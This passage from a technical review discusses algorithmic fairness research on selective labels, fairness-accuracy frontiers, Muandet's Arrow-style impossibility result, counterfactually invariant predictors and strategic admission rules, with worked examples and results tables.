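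Their final guarantee has a gap because it relies on an upper limit for the average error, which does not rule out a large negative error. If predictions for rejected people are 30 points too low and the margin for uncertainty is 30 points, the upper limit is zero and the condition appears to hold. Yet these pessimistic errors are the ones that keep a bank rejecting people it should accept. Applying the same argument to the error with its sign reversed would repair the proof, though the limits can be loose in practice.

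Their algorithm, SELLF, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and reward. It penalises both observed disparity and policies whose rejected applicants look very different from those accepted before. The second penalty favours policies that accept people whose outcomes are uncertain.

They tested SELLF in three simulated environments built from real data, with a disparity tolerance of 0.05. The lending environment used FICO data and a cost of 0.8. The bail environment used COMPAS data and a cost of 0.9, and a released person's record grew with each reoffence. The school admission environment used data from a Brazilian national exam, and a place on a preparatory course raised a student's chance of passing later. The main text gives the cost for school admission as 0.5, but the appendix gives it as 0.4. The table compares SELLF with a standard learner trained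 only to maximise reward and with an existing fairness method that was given every true outcome. Each method started with 1,000 units, and the table shows its gain or loss.

| Environment and criterion | Result | Reward only | Saw all outcomes | SELLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, equality of opportunity | Disparity | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| | Gain | 625 | 157 | 246 |
| Bail, accuracy parity | Disparity | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
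| | Gain | −1 | −80 | −9 |
| School, qualification parity | Disparity | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| | Gain | 220 | 69 | 132 |

The lending result is the most impressive. Three other fairness methods, which measured disparity only among accepted people, ended with true disparities between 0.30 and 0.41, about the same as the learner that ignored fairness. SELLF removed almost all of the disparity but lost about 60 percent of the gain. A variant that rejected anyone with less than a 25 percent chance of acceptance earned 326 and kept disparity at about 0.05. A lender may not need to explore among all applicants, at least in this simulation.

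The other results are weaker. No method reached the tolerance in school admission. In the bail environment no method made a gain, so a court following this utility would do best to release nobody. With equality of opportunity as the criterion instead, two methods released nobody and achieved a perfect disparity score of zero. In lending under accuracy parity, SELLF's disparity was 0.07, worse than the 0.04 of the learner that ignored fairness.

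SELLF's lead over the method that saw all outcomes is also hard to interpret, because the two differ in more than their access to labels. The reported spread comes from running each method 10 times after training it only once, so it leaves out variation between training runs.

A changing population also makes exploration more harmful to the people subjected to it. In the lending data, people in the lowest score classes are more likely to default than to repay, so lending to them tends to lower their scores further. Nearly half of the Black applicants are in the lowest two of ten classes, so they would bear much of the harm from indiscriminate exploration. Under qualification parity, every method, including the one with access to all outcomes, left a disparity of 0.42. The 2020 paper counts a failed loan as a cost to the bank, but in this setting it also hurts the borrower's future applications.

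### When a judge sees more than the record

All these methods assume that no unrecorded factor affects both the decision and the outcome. That assumption fails if a judge reacts to something outside the file, such as a defendant's manner in court.

In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study what can be concluded about the fairness-accuracy frontier when some outcomes are missing. A rule is on the frontier if no other rule based on the same features does better on one of three measures (accuracy for each of the two groups and closeness to demographic parity) without doing worse on another. If an existing rule is off the frontier, a regulator could demand a better one. Missing outcomes make it hard to establish that a rule is off the frontier, because they affect both its scores and those of every alternative.

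They fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that the existing rule is right about every one of them, which is the assumption most favourable to it. Suppose 100 defendants have the same file and the rule would detain them all. Judges released 70 of them, and 60 of those did not reoffend. The method assumes that all 30 detained defendants would have reoffended. Detaining everyone is then wrong in 60 cases, and releasing everyone is wrong in 40. Releasing everyone is therefore more accurate whatever the 30 would have done, and whatever led the judges to detain them.

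Liu and colleagues prove that this single check is enough. If the existing rule is off the frontier even under the most favourable assumption, they can construct one alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no further from parity, whatever the missing outcomes are. They also find the alternative with the largest guaranteed improvement for both groups.

Because the method assumes so little, the check will often be inconclusive. If judges had released only 40 of the 100 defendants and 35 had stayed out of trouble, detention would be wrong in 35 cases and release in 65 under the assumption most favourable to detention. The data would then not show which is better. For a group of identical files, the check is conclusive only if known mistakes make up more than half of all cases. The method also treats a wrongful detention and a wrongful release as equally bad, which corresponds to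 a cost of 0.5 in the 2020 formula.

It also does not remove the need for varied decisions. The proofs require the data to include, for every kind of file, some released defendants who reoffended and some who did not. A strict cut-off on the recorded features would leave some kinds of file with no outcomes. Judges who disagree, or who respond to things outside the file, can supply the variation that a lottery supplies in the 2020 paper. Rules on the frontier never randomise, which agrees with the 2020 view that randomness is useful for collecting data but has no place in the ideal final rule.

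If the files do contain everything relevant and every kind of defendant has a high enough chance of release, researchers can use inverse propensity weights to estimate the whole frontier from the data. Liu and colleagues provide statistical tests for that case. As of October 2026, they had not applied either approach to real data.

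## Muandet's later work on fairness: counterfactuals, conflicts between groups and competing selectors

The 2020 paper measures fairness by acceptance rates and assumes a single lender makes every decision. Muandet's later work drops both simplifications. In June 2022 he asked whether a learning algorithm can serve several groups without always favouring one of them. Later that year he, Kilbertus and three others studied whether a person's score would have changed if their sex had been different. A paper first posted in 2023 studies colleges that compete for applicants, who adapt to the admission rules.

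### When groups disagree about the best model

Muandet (2022), in *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence*, applies social choice theory to machine learning. He treats each group as a voter who ranks the available models by their error rates for that group. The learning algorithm then has the job of an electoral system, which must turn conflicting rankings into one choice. Suppose three groups of equal size face these error rates:

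| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10% | 12% | 14% |
| Group 2 | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Group 3 | 14% | 17% | 11% |

Majority voting produces a cycle. Groups 1 and 3 prefer model A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Whichever model the algorithm picks, two of the three groups would do better under another.

Muandet sets four conditions for a good algorithm:

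- Pareto optimality: if one model has a lower error rate than another for every group, the algorithm prefers it.
- Independence of irrelevant hypotheses: the choice among some models depends only on how each group ranks those models.
- Invariance restriction: the choice stays the same if someone rescales one group's error rates, by adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number.
- Collective intelligence: no single group always gets its way.

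He also requires internal consistency. Among other things, if the algorithm picks a model from a long list, it must also pick that model from any shorter list that includes it. Majority voting fails this test here. If it picked A from all three models, it would also have to pick A over C, but C wins the vote between them.

No algorithm can meet all these requirements for every possible set of error rates when there are three or more groups (Theorem 1). The theorem adapts a result about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. The proof starts with a set of groups that always prevails when its members agree, and shows that a smaller set must do so too.

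Suppose groups 1 and 3 are such a set. Both prefer A to B, so the algorithm ranks A above B. If it also ranks A above C, group 1 has prevailed alone, because the other two groups prefer C to A. Otherwise, it ranks C at least as high as A and therefore above B, so group 3 has prevailed alone, because the other two prefer B to C. The independence condition extends this power to every other pair of models, and repeating the argument always leaves a single group with that power. The argument needs three models but only two groups, so the result also covers a lender that compares men with women, although Muandet states it only for three or more groups.

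By Corollary 1, if the fourth condition is dropped, the only algorithm left is one that minimises one group's error rate and ignores the other groups. Muandet concludes that under the first three conditions "there is no room left for fairness". The corollary is slightly too strong, because the algorithm could still use a second group's errors to choose between models that are equally good for the first, though this would do little for the second group.

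The invariance restriction is the hardest condition to accept. Compared with model A, model B raises the error rates of groups 1 and 3 by two and three points but cuts group 2's by twenty. Most people would choose model B because it has the lowest average error rate, at 13 percent, and the lowest rate for the worst-off group, at 17 percent. The restriction rules out this reasoning because it requires the algorithm to make the same choice even if group 2's error rates under the three models were 11, 10 and 10.5 percent, in which case model A would have the lowest average.

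The restriction also rules out common fairness criteria from the start. If two groups have equal error rates, adding ten points to one group's rate makes them unequal, so an algorithm that must ignore such changes cannot aim for equal error rates. Demographic parity also requires comparing groups in this way. The theorem therefore gives a reason to compare groups openly, but it does not show that their interests cannot be reconciled.

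Muandet defends the restriction by questioning whether such comparisons mean anything. He asks whether an updated face recognition system would bring the same improvement for white people as for Black people, and whether a new diagnostic system would help a hospital in Thailand as much as one in Baltimore. He calls this problem "informational incomparability". It is serious when comparing harm, since a wrongful refusal may hurt a poor applicant more than a rich one, but much less serious when counting errors, because twenty fewer mistakes per hundred people is the same number in any group. Someone still has to decide how much each mistake matters, as the social planner of Rambachan and colleagues does by giving each group a weight.

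Muandet's preferred solution is to learn enough about the groups to make comparisons possible. He would have to loosen his independence condition as well as drop the invariance restriction, because the independence condition by itself limits the algorithm to rankings. The algorithm could then use the actual error rates of the models it is comparing.

Muandet sees drawbacks in the other options. One could assume that the groups share some structure that prevents the worst conflicts, but this is hard to test. Giving up internal consistency would make it very hard to choose between types of model, and giving up Pareto optimality could mean choosing a model that is worse for everyone.

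The paper is also Muandet's most direct statement on what he calls the democratisation of AI. He argues that fair and democratic algorithms first need a secure and trustworthy way for people and institutions to share data and other information about how a model affects them. Privacy law, the limits of measurement and cultural differences make this sharing difficult. He calls it "a sign of ignorance" to pretend that anyone can identify all the differences between two cultures.

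### Would the score change if the applicant's sex were different?

Suppose an employer uses a model that scores job applicants by their years of uninterrupted work. The model does not use sex as an input, but if women take more career breaks to look after children, sex still affects the score. In *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022) aim to remove such effects.

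Their method rests on a causal model, which describes how each variable depends on its causes. To estimate what score a woman would have received as a man, one first uses her file to infer characteristics that it does not record. One then sets her sex to male, keeps those characteristics fixed, and works out the career break and score that would follow. If her three-year break would have lasted one year and her score would have been higher, the scoring model fails the test.

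Formally, a prediction Ŷ is counterfactually invariant in an attribute A, with respect to recorded features W, if

P(Ŷ_a | W = w) = P(Ŷ_a′ | W = w)

for all values a and a′ of the attribute and all values w of the features. Here Ŷ_a is the prediction after setting the attribute to a, and W = w picks out the people the comparison is about, as they were before the change.

Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person if their sex had been different. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, therefore concluded that invariance cannot be checked directly. Quinzan and colleagues look for a condition they can check with ordinary data. Finding it requires a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

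In the hiring example, suppose sex and home region both affect career breaks, and all three affect job performance. Region then creates a link between breaks and performance that is not an effect of the breaks. The researcher must choose a set of variables S, here the region, that blocks all such non-causal links without blocking the effects. The main theorem is that the score is counterfactually invariant in sex if it is independent of sex and career breaks among people from the same region. The theorem also assumes that the unrecorded cause of each feature can be worked out from the feature and its recorded causes. This holds, for example, if a person's career break is the usual length for their sex and region plus a personal deviation.

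A model that gives each file one fixed score can meet this condition exactly only by giving everyone from the same region the same score, since any other difference would depend on sex or career breaks. Fawkes and Evans (2023) proved a similar result in a different way in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*. They showed that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only inputs that the attribute does not affect, so it must be constant if the attribute affects every input.

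Quinzan and colleagues therefore trade invariance off against accuracy. They train the model to minimise

prediction error + γ · HSCIC,

where γ sets the weight of the penalty. HSCIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt conditional independence criterion, draws on Muandet's work on kernel methods. It represents a whole distribution as a single point in a mathematical space, so that one can measure the distance between two distributions. For each value of S, it compares the actual joint distribution of scores and features with the one they would have if they were independent.

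If half of a region's applicants are women and half of all applicants get high scores, independence requires a quarter of the applicants to be women with high scores. If the actual share is a tenth, the distance is positive and the model is penalized. To choose γ, the paper recommends deciding how much accuracy to give up, such as five percent, and using the largest γ that stays within that limit.

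The experiment closest to fairness uses census records from the UCI Adult dataset to predict whether a person's income exceeds a threshold. The protected attributes, sex and age, are assumed to affect marital status, education and work, but not race or nationality, which make up the set S. As γ rose, accuracy fell and then levelled off. Near full invariance, the method was about as accurate as a simple rule that uses only features that sex and age do not affect. Once γ reached 5, the method was less accurate than a model that merely left out sex and age, but more invariant. Quinzan and colleagues plotted these results from four runs without giving exact accuracies, and they used a fitted model to generate the counterfactuals because the true ones are unknown.

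The theory predicts the simple rule's similar accuracy, because full invariance leaves only race and nationality to predict from. A model could thus be perfectly invariant to sex and age while judging people entirely by race and nationality, so the fairness of invariance depends on which attributes are protected.

The paper gives exact figures for artificial data, where the true counterfactuals are known. The authors set the attribute to many different values for each case and measured how much the prediction varied, with zero meaning full invariance. The figures in the table are all multiplied by 1,000. The older residual method keeps the part of each affected feature that the attribute does not explain.

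| Method | Error, data 1 | Variation, data 1 | Error, data 2 | Variation, data 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, γ = 0.001 | 0.01 | 55 | 0.0006 | 56 |
| Penalty, γ = 1 | 3.5 | 49 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Unaffected features only | 10.3 | 0 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Residual method | 2.7 | 60 | 4.0 | 26 |

On the second dataset, the penalty removed almost all the variation, and predictions were still more accurate than those of the rule restricted to unaffected features. On the first, it removed only about a tenth of the variation, while the error grew nearly 300-fold. With γ at 0.8, the penalty did better than the residual method on both measures in both datasets.

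An employer with real data could not measure this variation and would have to rely on the HSCIC estimate. The two measures moved closely together in one simulation, but the estimate looks less reliable on the first dataset in the table. The rule that uses only unaffected features meets the independence condition exactly there, so its HSCIC should be zero, but the estimate was 0.041. The penalised model with γ = 1 scored slightly better, at 0.038, even though its predictions still varied a great deal, so a low estimate does not guarantee that a model is fair.

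Results with many variables also conflict. Quinzan and colleagues report that the penalty worked with as many as 100 protected attributes. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, compared it with their own method and found that the penalty became less efficient as the number of dimensions grew and failed completely at 20.

The definition also allows unequal treatment of individuals, because it compares distributions. For example, suppose 100 applicants have the same degree and W records only the degree. If changing their sex would raise 20 scores from low to high and lower 20 others from high to low, the distribution would stay the same, although 40 people would get a different result. Including sex and all the model's inputs in W rules out such cases.

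The need for a causal graph is harder to avoid. A critic can nearly always suggest a hidden common cause that the graph omits, and Quinzan and colleagues concede that they struggled to find convincing real examples where their assumptions hold.

### Colleges that compete for applicants

In *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection*, Vo, Aadil and colleagues (2024) study applicants who change their behaviour in response to a published rule. In their main example, colleges announce how much weight they give to SAT scores and school grades, and applicants work on whatever counts. If better school grades lead to better college grades but SAT preparation does not, a college that rewards SAT scores encourages effort that does not help its students.

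Vo and colleagues judge a rule by its effects on applicants' later results and chances of admission. They regard a reduced chance as unjust if the applicant would have done better under a rule based on the true causes of success. This criterion differs from demographic parity and counterfactual invariance because it does not involve comparing groups or changing a protected attribute.

A college that wants high grades among its own students has two ways to get them. It can pick students who would do well anyway, or it can reward the kind of work that improves results. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, the best weights point in the direction

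α + γℰℰᵀθ*.

The vector α describes how weighting each feature improves the selection of students, and the second term describes how that weighting improves the students themselves. The second term combines the true effects of the features, θ*, with a matrix ℰ that turns effort into results and a number γ for how much applicants care about the college. This γ is unrelated to the penalty weight above.

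Suppose α is (0.5, 0) and the second term is (0, 0.5), so SAT scores help only with selection and school grades only with improvement. The weight vector can have a length of at most 1. The college gains 0.5 if it puts all the weight on school grades, and 0.71 if it gives each feature a weight of 0.71, with half of that gain coming from selection and half from improvement. It therefore prefers the second rule, although that rule produces 29 percent less improvement.

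To find out which features affect college grades, the college has to account for unrecorded differences in background. Students from advantaged homes may have higher SAT scores and also do better at college for other reasons. Earlier researchers proposed varying the weight given to each feature in admissions and observing how grades change. This works if the college sees everyone's grades, but it sees only those of the students it admits. When it gives more weight to the SAT, it admits more advantaged students, average grades rise, and SAT preparation appears to improve grades even if it has no effect.

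In the 2020 paper, applicants' features do not depend on the rule, so occasional random acceptance can make up for selective labels. Here the rule also changes the features, so random acceptance alone would not separate the effect of better grades from that of a better background.

Vo and colleagues solve this by multiplying all the weights by the same number. If a college doubles both weights, applicants work harder, but if they all respond equally, their ranking does not change. The college admits the same kinds of students as before, so any change in their average results must come from the change in their features. If average school grades rose by 0.2 points, the other feature stayed the same, and average college grades rose by 0.1, each extra point in school grades would raise college grades by 0.5. When both features change, the college needs at least two such comparisons.

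Competition complicates this, because applicants also respond to other colleges' rules and can attend only one college. If a rival changes its weights at the wrong moment, the mix of students who enrol changes too, so all the colleges have to scale their weights in the same rounds. In simulations with two colleges, coordination removed the bias in the estimates. In a simulation with three, the two colleges already cooperating got better estimates when the third joined.

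This is part of the case for a regulator, who could organise the cooperation and then use the estimates to set limits. One proposed limit requires a college's rule to encourage real improvement rather than decline. This requirement is weak, since the college in the example above would satisfy it despite giving up 29 percent of the possible improvement.

The simulations suggest that a regulator could require more of colleges without lowering their results much. A college that chose its own best rule achieved an average of 2.530, compared with 2.511 under the rule based on true causes, a difference of less than one percent. With two colleges, the difference was about as small and within the margin of error.

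The protection for admission chances is less convincing. Vo and colleagues derive an upper bound on the probability that an applicant's chance falls by more than a given amount, but they assume that the college's best rule also produces the most improvement. The bound therefore does not cover cases where these two goals conflict, which are the reason for regulation. They also count a general rise in scores as better chances for everyone, which cannot be true when a college has a fixed number of places.

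The assumption that all applicants respond equally matters most for fairness. In the simulation, disadvantaged students start with lower scores but gain as much as everyone else from the same incentive. If richer students can pay for tutors, doubling the weights would move those students up the ranking, and the estimates would again mix the effect of background with the effect of grades.

The experiment also burdens applicants. In the model, the cost of effort grows with the square of the effort, so doubling the weights doubles everyone's effort and quadruples its cost without improving anyone's place in the ranking. Applicants may learn more, but the paper's measure of their welfare leaves out the cost of the extra effort.
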